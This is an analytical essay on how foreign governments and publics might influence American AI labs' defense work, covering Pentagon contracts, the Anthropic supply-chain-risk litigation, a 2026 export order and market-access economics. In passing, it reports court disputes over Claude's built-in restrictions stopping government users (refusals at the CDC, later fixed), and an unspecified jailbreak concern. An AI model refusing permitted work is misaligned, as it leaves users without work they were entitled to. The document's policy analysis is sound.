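# What Leverage Non-US Publics and Governments Have over American AI Labs' Defense Work

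## What American AI labs do for the US military, and what foreign leverage would mean

Since 2025 the US military has bought artificial intelligence from companies that also sell chatbots to the public. The four main American labs, meaning US-based developers of the most capable models, are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini with its London-based unit DeepMind; and xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Soldiers and analysts use these models through software and cloud computing from suppliers such as Palantir and Microsoft.

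Both parties to these contracts are American, and American law governs them. But military staff use the models to analyze intelligence about foreign countries and plan operations on foreign soil, and some allied armed forces depend on the same software. Foreigners, whether British or Iranian, have no vote on this work and no contract to enforce. But some buy the labs' products, write the rules for markets where the labs sell, or work in the labs' offices. Whether any of that lets them change what the labs do for the Pentagon depends first on what the work is.

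### Models, engineers and advice

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave each of the four labs a contract worth up to $200 million. The official purpose was to develop AI workflows for key national security missions (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*), a description that could cover almost any work. More detail came out over a year later, when the news site The Intercept won the release of more than 400 pages of contract records through a Freedom of Information lawsuit. Government censors had blacked out much of the text, but the rest describes work that goes well beyond a sale of software (The Intercept, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

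Each lab agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The labs brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and they comment on its AI strategy. Google also agreed to explain how America's adversaries use AI. In exchange, the labs may receive test datasets, briefings on military missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies join tabletop exercises simulating a crisis and forecast the dangers of their own upcoming models.

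An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated February 27, 2026, added OpenAI engineers who help government staff install and use the system. They "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a given region. A foreign government that wanted OpenAI to stop its defense work would therefore be asking it to withdraw staff and advice as well as a model.

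Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had used Claude in its bombardment of Iran, including to identify targets. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of that war, he said he did not know. This matters for anyone abroad who hopes to get a promise from a lab, because a company that cannot see how the military uses its model cannot vouch for that use.

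The Pentagon widened the arrangement on May 1, 2026, when it announced deals with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (Department of War, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Many accounts give the number as seven because the first release left out Oracle, which the Pentagon added a few hours later (Breaking Defense, 2026). Anthropic is missing because it refused the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon then declared it a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a company from military contracts, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

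Everyday office work runs on a separate portal, GenAI.mil. More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used it by May 2026, and ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini there on August 31, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The user count measures little beyond reach. One official complained to the same reporter in September that the portal did not let staff build agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), although the May release had cited hundreds of thousands of them.

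The terms of the May agreements remain mostly secret. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained in a letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that Congress had received no details beyond the permission for "lawful operational use". She asked whether all eight companies had signed the same language, and why the list included Reflection, which had not yet released a public model. Outsiders know the terms only from what the companies choose to publish, leaks and the censored records.

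### The all-lawful-uses clause

The most important contract term is "any lawful use". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth told officials in an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) to write it into every contract for AI services within 180 days and to use models free of company policies "that may limit lawful military applications".

Until then, a lab could add its own restrictions to those in the law. Anthropic's July 2025 contract included restrictions that the administration had accepted, as Rosen recounts in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. An all-lawful-uses clause removes such restrictions and leaves US law as the only limit.

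That limit is weak in places. No statute forbids the American military to use lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren pointed out. The main rule on them, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it is internal policy that the department can rewrite. In June, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Moreover, "lawful" means lawful under American law, as American officials read it, so a use that would break German or EU law can satisfy the clause.

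Google gave up more control than OpenAI in its agreement with the Pentagon. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company accepted "all lawful purposes" but kept full discretion over its safety stack (the filters and monitoring software around the model), cloud-only delivery, security-cleared OpenAI staff in the loop, and a reference to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so that a later change in the law would not loosen the contract. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). It also has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the contract wording quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

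It is still disputed how firm OpenAI's version is. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the released records include a contract text asking for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say this was a draft and that OpenAI rejected the phrase. A government lawyer had first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours.

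Even if the better terms are real, a lab needs a way to enforce them. Duffy argued in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI can do so only by being free to walk away. OpenAI would answer that its filters and cleared staff let it check compliance. But in the June memorandum Trump directed agencies to ensure, by contract if necessary, that no company is able to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. It is hard to see how a lab could keep full discretion over its filters under that instruction, and nobody outside the government and OpenAI knows whether the lab's discretion or the instruction prevailed in the May agreement.

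### Whom the limits protect

Three labs have made their red lines public, or have seen them leak. Side by side they look alike.

| Company | Limit on surveillance | Limit on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, contract language published February and March 2026 | No intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals" | The model may not independently direct such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
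| Google, April 2026, as quoted by eWeek | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight and control | The same wording, with target selection included |
| Anthropic, terms it asked for and the Pentagon refused, from Amodei | No mass domestic surveillance | No fully autonomous weapons at present |

The word "domestic" appears in every row. In American surveillance law a "U.S. person" is, roughly, a citizen or a permanent resident, so OpenAI's wording does not cover a Spaniard in Madrid. Rosen, who directs a technology policy program at Oxford, noted that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreign nationals. Allies have worried about such surveillance since 2013, when Edward Snowden disclosed the reach of American intelligence collection.

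The omission is deliberate. Amodei wrote that Anthropic supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence. He gave two arguments against mass domestic surveillance, and only the second is specific to a government's own people. The first is that AI can assemble scattered, harmless-looking records into a full picture of a person's life, which applies equally to foreigners. The second is that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. One can defend the line the labs have drawn on that second ground, because a government that watches its own voters can entrench itself against them, while nearly every state spies abroad and expects others to do the same. But even foreigners who accept this reasoning are left with no protection.

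Government policy makes the same distinction between Americans and people abroad. In the June memorandum Trump barred "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and promised respect for laws on the privacy of American citizens. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the ban as one on surveillance of US citizens. Even if the ban is read more broadly, it would do little for people abroad, since spying on them is often authorized and lawful in the United States. Warren's questions about surveillance likewise concern the data of US nationals.

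Two terms that the labs negotiated for other reasons also give people abroad some protection. The limits on autonomous weapons apply regardless of nationality, and the people such weapons endanger are mostly foreigners. Amodei said he wanted the limits because the technology is too unreliable and would endanger American troops and civilians, so the protection could lapse as the technology improves. OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, may not use its services without a new agreement. Until one is signed, the exclusion probably protects foreigners more than any clause about surveillance, because that agency intercepts communications abroad.

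Americans' own protection may also have gaps. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal with the Department of Defense* raises the question of what a ban on "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance means for Americans whose records are in a large dataset that the military collected for another purpose.

### Four different things a foreigner might want

Complaints from abroad about this work often mix aims that call for different means. Someone might want a lab to do no defense work at all. Some of the Google DeepMind staff in Britain who voted to unionize in May 2026, amid concern over the Pentagon deal, lean that way, though one told WIRED only that the union would let staff demand a say in how customers use Google's products, as Semafor reported in *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026).

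Foreign publics and governments that want a say over how the US military uses a lab's AI are asking to change the terms of the contract while keeping it in place. Such terms are hard to win because the Pentagon must also agree to them, and since January 2026 its policy has been to refuse limits set by a company.

Protecting non-Americans is an even narrower aim. It might take one more sentence in a contract, giving foreigners, or just the citizens of allied countries, the same promise that OpenAI makes to Americans. US law or a treaty could also protect them without involving a lab.

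Last, a government may want to keep its own access to the models. The British Ministry of Defence gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir, Rosen writes, and when the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, allies with the same models in shared systems had to ask whether they could keep using them. This is a real worry, but it concerns what Washington lets foreigners have. A country could win guaranteed access to every American model and still have no influence over what the labs do for the Pentagon. It could also lose access through an export control, a legal order against supplying a technology to foreigners, while the defense work continued unchanged. Politicians who speak of "dependence on American AI" often mean access, and a policy that ends that dependence need not affect the military work.

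### When a company gives way

Leverage, as the word is used here, is the ability to change what a company does by threatening a credible cost, or offering a gain, larger than what the change would cost it. Disapproval is not leverage, and neither is a boycott too small for the company to notice. For a threat, the condition is a short inequality. The company yields when

p × C > V + W

where p is the chance, in the company's own estimate, that the foreigner will carry out the threat; C is what the company would lose if that happened; V is the value of the work it would have to give up; and W is the penalty it expects from Washington for giving it up. An offer works the same way, with C as the gain and p as the chance that the foreigner delivers it.

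This example sets V at $100 million a year, because OpenAI's prototype contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. The other figures are invented. Suppose a group of countries threatens to close markets worth $3 billion a year to the lab, and the lab thinks there is a one in ten chance that they will do it. The expected loss is $300 million a year, three times the value of the contract, so the lab should drop the work if there are no other considerations. Now suppose the lab also expects retaliation from Washington costing it $1 billion a year if it drops the work. The right-hand side rises to $1.1 billion, and the lab will keep the contract unless it thinks the foreign threat is more than about 37 percent likely to be carried out.

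The probability p depends on how much carrying out the threat would harm the people making it. A government that shuts ChatGPT out of its market takes the product away from its own firms and schools, and it may face American tariffs as well. If it cannot bear that harm, the lab will guess so, and p will fall towards zero however large C is. The harm is easier to bear with an outside option, meaning something to fall back on if dealings break off, so a country with a good model of its own or a willing seller elsewhere can make more believable threats.

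V includes more than money. The labs also get briefings they could not buy and a say in Pentagon strategy, and some of their leaders think the work is right. Amodei wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. In the same statement, he said Anthropic had forgone several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is at least as much as the $200 million ceiling on its 2025 Pentagon contract. A lab that can give up that much on principle will not keep working with the Pentagon just for the contract money, but it may do so out of conviction or fear of W.

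A foreign government would not reduce the penalty, W, by making a smaller demand, such as a clause on surveillance of its citizens that left the rest of the contract alone. The clause itself would cost the lab almost no money. But Hegseth's memorandum is aimed at company limits in general, and the Pentagon turned on Anthropic when it was asking for only two exceptions and allowing every other use.

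### The questions to put to each case

The terms of the inequality are hard to measure from outside, but each depends on facts people can look up or at least argue about. Four questions cover most of those facts.

Foreign leverage over a lab depends on how much the particular people making a threat can take away, which is usually much less than the lab's whole income abroad. The loss need not be in sales. Semafor noted that British law confines a union's influence to matters like working conditions, but suggested that the DeepMind union could still embarrass Google and perhaps slow its investment in Britain.

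Foreign leverage depends on whether the company can separate the disputed use from its foreign business. If the military version of a model runs on its own networks, under its own contract, a foreign rule against that version doesn't affect anything the lab sells abroad. A foreign government or public has to threaten the civilian product instead, which harms its own side more and makes the threat less believable. Classified networks are separate by design, but the engineers, the underlying model and the company's name are much harder to divide between military and civilian work.

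If another supplier can step in, a lab may yield to foreign pressure and the military work may continue without it. Hegseth's memorandum told program managers to build systems whose parts they can replace quickly, without help from the main contractor. By September 2026, a senior Pentagon official put the share of classified work already moved off Anthropic's models at about 90 percent, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Easy replacement also affects the inequality, because the foreign government gains less by carrying out its threat, which lowers p, and the lab knows that a rival will take over any work it gives up. Pressure on one lab therefore works differently from pressure on all of them at once.

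An American lab could lose federal contracts for complying with a foreign law. In the June memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to end contracts and subcontracts with companies whose conduct has repeatedly gone against its policies, one of which is that no company may be able to switch off a system the troops rely on. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year where American national security requires them, but there is no exception for a company that acted because a foreign law required it to. Before the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, a senior defense official told Axios that the department would "make sure they pay a price", a remark that other labs could also read and that Duffy quotes as evidence of retaliation.

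## The view that Washington decides and foreigners have little say

Skeptics about foreign leverage hold that W, the penalty a lab expects from Washington, determines the lab's decisions about defense work regardless of foreign pressure. A foreign government can close its own market to a lab, but the lab can keep selling in others. The American government can cancel the lab's federal contracts, scare off its private customers and bar it from offering its best product to non-Americans. It can do this within hours because the lab and the people who run it are under its jurisdiction, and the lab cannot operate without its permission.

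In 2026 the Trump administration did all three things to Anthropic. Skeptics rely heavily on that record, so the points on which the company won matter too.

### Two limits and a deadline

Neither limit Anthropic defended was new. American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic's usage policy for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as Judge Rita Lin recounts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy was otherwise looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon raised no security objection to the policy and, after 18 months of vetting, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance.

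In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing all lawful uses. The company gave up most of them but kept those two. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, traded draft wording by email. Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another vendor if they could not agree.

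Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its affiliates and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national security, to take Claude without the restrictions. Lin later said that these threats contradict each other, since using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security and applying the label meant treating it as a danger.

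Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

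Michael's four-page risk memorandum, dated March 2, and Hegseth's formal determination, dated March 3, came afterward. Anthropic received its letter on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department stopped using Claude within days. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients and cut its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

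That estimate gives a rough value for W of $2 billion, the least that "multiple billions" can mean. With the earlier figures of $100 million a year for the contract and $3 billion for the foreign markets under threat, the lab should give way to the foreigners only if it thinks they are at least 70 percent likely to act, up from about 37 percent with the invented W. The estimate may be too high, because Anthropic had reason to give a large figure for its losses in a lawsuit, and because the figure was based on Hegseth's ban on all business with contractors, which did not stand.

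### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Press accounts often merge the cases, which makes the rulings seem to contradict each other.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the risk of sabotage must come from | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the Pentagon can block | Supplies for its national security systems | Contracts with the company, and subcontracts that use it for the department's work |
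| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Latest ruling | August 27, 2026: Lin found the designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: the judges upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |

Lin had suspended the government's measures on March 26. In August she ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She also found that the company did not fit the definition in § 3252. Congress wrote that law in 2010 out of concern about attacks through a globalized technology industry, and the Pentagon's instructions had described the risk as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The law did not allow Hegseth to order contractors to boycott the company. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers,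 and Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

The other statute comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit may review its use. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while the case ran. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

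Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Rao joined and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from. He reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped government users from doing what they wanted, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. Lin had found similar evidence weak. The refusals she examined were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had fixed the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the February orders that he had no objection to the overseas operation.

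The judges also disagreed about what the Pentagon was punishing. Lin concluded that it was criticism, because the private talks had stayed polite and the penalties came the day after Amodei's public statement. Katsas concluded that it was the refusal of a contract term the department considered essential. The difference matters to a foreign government that wants a lab's contract to include even one sentence protecting its citizens. If Lin is right, a lab runs less risk by asking for the sentence quietly than by campaigning for it, but on Katsas's view asking quietly wouldn't help, because turning down the Pentagon's wording is itself grounds for exclusion.

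Supporters of the government think Katsas described the real problem. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful military uses. By contrast, *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a tech trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, criticized the D.C. Circuit's ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors unsure where they stand.

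For now, the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its own contracts and from subcontracts for its own work, but under § 4713 it may not stop a defense contractor from using Claude for other customers. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favored the executive.

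### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The Commerce Department dealt the second blow, which officially had nothing to do with the Pentagon. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its most capable model, after testing it with the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute. On June 12 the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5 without a license.

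The order covered foreigners both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". The order made no exception for allies, so British citizens lost access to a model that their government's institute had helped to test. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

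Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards, which officials had described only verbally. Anthropic judged the jailbreak narrow and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without one.

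Lawyers doubted the legal basis of the order as much as the reason for it. Commerce regularly sends private "is-informed" letters telling a company that it needs a license for particular dealings, often sales of chip technology to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* said that the use of such a letter was familiar but that its breadth was unprecedented. An export-control expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* said that Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Commerce had never used.

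The most serious doubt about the order is whether using a model remotely counts as an export. When someone in Paris types a question into Claude, they receive an answer, but the model stays on a server. Experts told the Miami Herald that export regulations do not control this kind of access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) likewise describes the extension to mere access as a new step, which also unsettles cloud-computing firms. If the experts are right, a court might have struck the order down. Within a week, members of Congress from both parties also questioned the order in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office.

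The two sides settled before any ruling. In late June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners, including major American firms and agencies, and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). For a few days, a French engineer at a listed American company could use a model that French companies not on the list could not. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely, and both models were available again the next day.

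In the letter, which Frenkel and Swanson of The New York Times saw, he wrote that Anthropic had taken steps "in close coordination with the US government" to deal with the risks. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* describes these steps as a set of security commitments. So Washington got something in exchange for lifting an order of doubtful legality, and it dealt only with Anthropic over it. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported.

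The June order concerned access, not defense work, and there is no proof that the earlier dispute caused it, although lawyers at Just Security noted that some observers suspected it did. Hegseth encouraged that suspicion two days after the order, when he wrote that his department had thrown Anthropic out "forever" and that each passing day proved it right (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). The motive is secondary for the skeptics, because a lab weighing a foreign request now knows that its government can take its main product off the market in an evening.

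### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to disclose the risks to its business when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus, released on October 26, devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company warns that its fight with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. Customers might delay purchases, drop them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan lists possible nationalization alongside the Pentagon dispute among the political risks.

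Lawyers write such passages broadly, partly to protect a company from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, so a warning is not a forecast. But the words "however the lawsuits end" somewhat support the skeptics. If the harm continues even after the lab wins in court, judges can reduce W but not eliminate it. Customers who ask for extra protection might also make Washington's actions more expensive for the lab, for instance by winning compensation when a model becomes unavailable. Such protection would help foreign buyers only with their own access.

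### How far the threat reaches

Anthropic kept both limits even though Hegseth threatened it with a loss that the company put in the billions, which is awkward for the skeptics. It had already dropped most of its other restrictions in ordinary bargaining, so the threat won the Pentagon nothing further. The threat may also have been badly made, since a threat works only if giving in brings safety. Lin read one of the government's court filings as conceding that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment on February 27 by accepting the terms.

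A skeptic can answer that the Pentagon did not need Anthropic to yield. Other labs accepted the clause, and within months the department had moved most of its classified work off Anthropic's models. A foreigner who wants a limit on military use needs every capable supplier to insist on it, because the Pentagon can use any supplier that does not. I think this is the better argument for the skeptical view, and it does not depend on how frightening W is.

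Courts are a more serious obstacle to Washington, since Lin struck down the widest of the February measures. But they were slow. Anthropic waited 27 days for the first injunction and six months for judgment, and customers were already leaving during those weeks. In June it complied at once, negotiated, and had its models back in 18 days. A company that compares the two episodes may decide that cooperating works better than suing. The rights at stake also belong to the company, so a foreign government that dislikes a lab's work for the Pentagon benefits from the First Amendment only if the lab takes the same position and is willing to go to court for it.

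Washington also has a reason to hold back, because losing foreign customers' trust and business would hurt the labs and, through them, American influence. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Roytburg that this reactive style of regulation has a chilling effect on research and that foreign customers may move to home-grown models. Skeptics reply that this depends on what those customers can buy instead. In Roytburg's summary, China has its own models and "Europe has no real answer". Until that changes, European firms may keep paying for American models even if they resent the June order.

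The June order is weaker evidence that Washington could use access to AI to force allies to comply, because it looks more like a hurried reaction than a plan. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)). Lutnick demanded nothing from any foreign government, and the order shut out American users as well as foreign ones. A threat against allies would need a stated demand and a way to spare people who were not its target. The order still counts against foreign leverage over the labs, because a lab has to fear a hasty order as much as a planned one.

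### The case against digital sovereignty

Allies could respond by building systems that no foreign government can switch off, a goal often called digital sovereignty. The State Department opposes this, and Jacob Helberg, its senior official for economic affairs, has argued against it. The economic argument on their side is strong. Training a leading model costs more than most countries can spend, and a country that settles for a weaker model of its own leaves its companies and army with worse tools than their competitors have. If it buys American models instead, it can spend the money on using AI well.

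But this advice is hard to reconcile with the skeptics' argument, though both favor Washington. The skeptics argue that foreigners have little influence because the American government can cut off a lab, or a lab's foreign users, whenever it likes. An ally can safely take the State Department's advice only if it trusts Washington not to do this. After June, an ally would reasonably ask for more than an assurance, such as a standing license for its citizens or advance notice of any cutoff.

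## Market access as a hold on the labs

People who believe that foreign governments have leverage point out that a lab earns far more from companies and consumers abroad than from its Pentagon contract. Foreign governments set the terms on which it may sell to those customers. They argue that a lab forced to choose between the two incomes would keep the larger one, and that foreigners have had little effect on defense work because they have never forced that choice.

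### Sales abroad and the Pentagon contract

The best figures come from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances to sell shares. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's 2025 revenue was $4.585 billion. About a third of that came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese newswire item on the filing. Foreign customers therefore paid Anthropic roughly $1.5 billion that year.

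The $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's Pentagon contract works out to $100 million a year, and the company's foreign sales in 2025 were about fifteen times that. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $11.555 billion, about $127 million a day, so a full year of the contract at its ceiling would have been worth less than one day's sales.

Losing foreign customers would also hurt a lab by more than the value of the lost sales, because labs commit to paying for computing power years ahead. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, about 80 percent of which it cannot cancel or must pay regardless of usage. But the effect is weaker while computing power is scarce. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment-research profile, puts the company's spending on costly short-term capacity in the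 third quarter of 2026 at $5 billion. A lab that short of capacity could probably have sold other customers much of what European customers gave up.

OpenAI does not appear to have published its revenue by region. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives only the total, $13.07 billion. Muppidi's *OpenAI's International Conundrum* cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that nearly 90 percent of OpenAI's users live outside the United States and Canada. But only about 5 percent of all users pay, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*, and advertisers pay far less to reach foreigners. Pinterest, which The Decoder uses as a comparison, earns $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere. Claude has a similar gap between use and income. Malay Mail (2025) reported that nearly 80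 percent of its consumer use came from abroad, compared with a third of revenue.

So a protest by millions of non-paying users in India or Brazil would cost a lab little in the short run. Business customers in rich countries matter more. Tech.eu's *UK and Germany among countries with highest ChatGPT enterprise customers, says OpenAI* (2025) names two of the largest business markets. Business subscriptions to ChatGPT in Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew sixfold in a year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Europe Business Growing Even As Bloc Shuns US Tech* (2025). That growth gives European governments more to take away from OpenAI, but it also means more European firms would object if they did.

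Google has the most to lose abroad. In 2024, its parent company, Alphabet, earned about 29 percent of its $350 billion revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, mostly from advertising. Yet Google accepted looser Pentagon terms than OpenAI. Foreign sales don't restrain a lab if no government has threatened them.

### Why the bigger market can lose

If the contract money were all that Anthropic stood to lose by giving up defense work, it should have dropped the work as soon as it saw a 7 percent chance that foreign governments would shut it out. Seven percent of its $1.5 billion in foreign sales is slightly more than the $100 million in contract money.

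Washington's penalty changes the answer. Anthropic estimated in court that W would be at least $2 billion for 2026, so C must also use 2026 foreign sales. Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue at $33.242 billion for the first nine months, without a regional split. If a third of that was again foreign, C is about $11 billion, and Anthropic should yield once it thinks a complete shutout from foreign markets is about 19 percent likely.

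Those odds look good for the advocates, but they assume that every foreign country acts together to take away the full $11 billion. If the EU acted alone and accounted for a quarter of foreign sales, which is an invented share, C would fall to about $2.8 billion and the threshold would rise to about 76 percent.

W can also grow, because Washington can scare off American customers, who supplied the other two thirds of Anthropic's revenue, some $22 billion over those nine months. If it scared off one American sale in seven, Anthropic would lose more than $3 billion, and even a European ban that Anthropic thought certain would not outweigh that loss. The foreign market therefore has to outweigh whatever part of the American market Washington can put at risk, not just the contract, which is tiny by comparison. Washington can also cut off foreign sales itself, as it did with the June 2026 order.

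Advocates can reply that W was smaller than Anthropic feared. The company's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Nobody knows how much it would have earned without the dispute, and Lin's injunction had suspended the measures by late March. Still, other labs saw a competitor defy the Pentagon and keep growing. If they concluded that defiance costs about $300 million a year, the EU acting alone would need to seem only about 14 percent likely to carry out its threat.

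### The Brussels effect and its conditions

A large market can also change what companies do without any threats. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect in her 2020 book of that name. A company adopts a European rule to sell in Europe, then finds that following it everywhere is cheaper than making two versions of its product. For example, the EU required phones to have a USB-C charging port from the end of 2024, and Apple switched the iPhone to that port worldwide in 2023.

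Bradford names five conditions. The market must be large, and its government must both want strict rules and have the skill and legal power to enforce them. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, rather than capital, which investors could move to a laxer country. Finally, the product must be non-divisible, meaning that law, technology or cost prevents the company from selling different versions in different markets.

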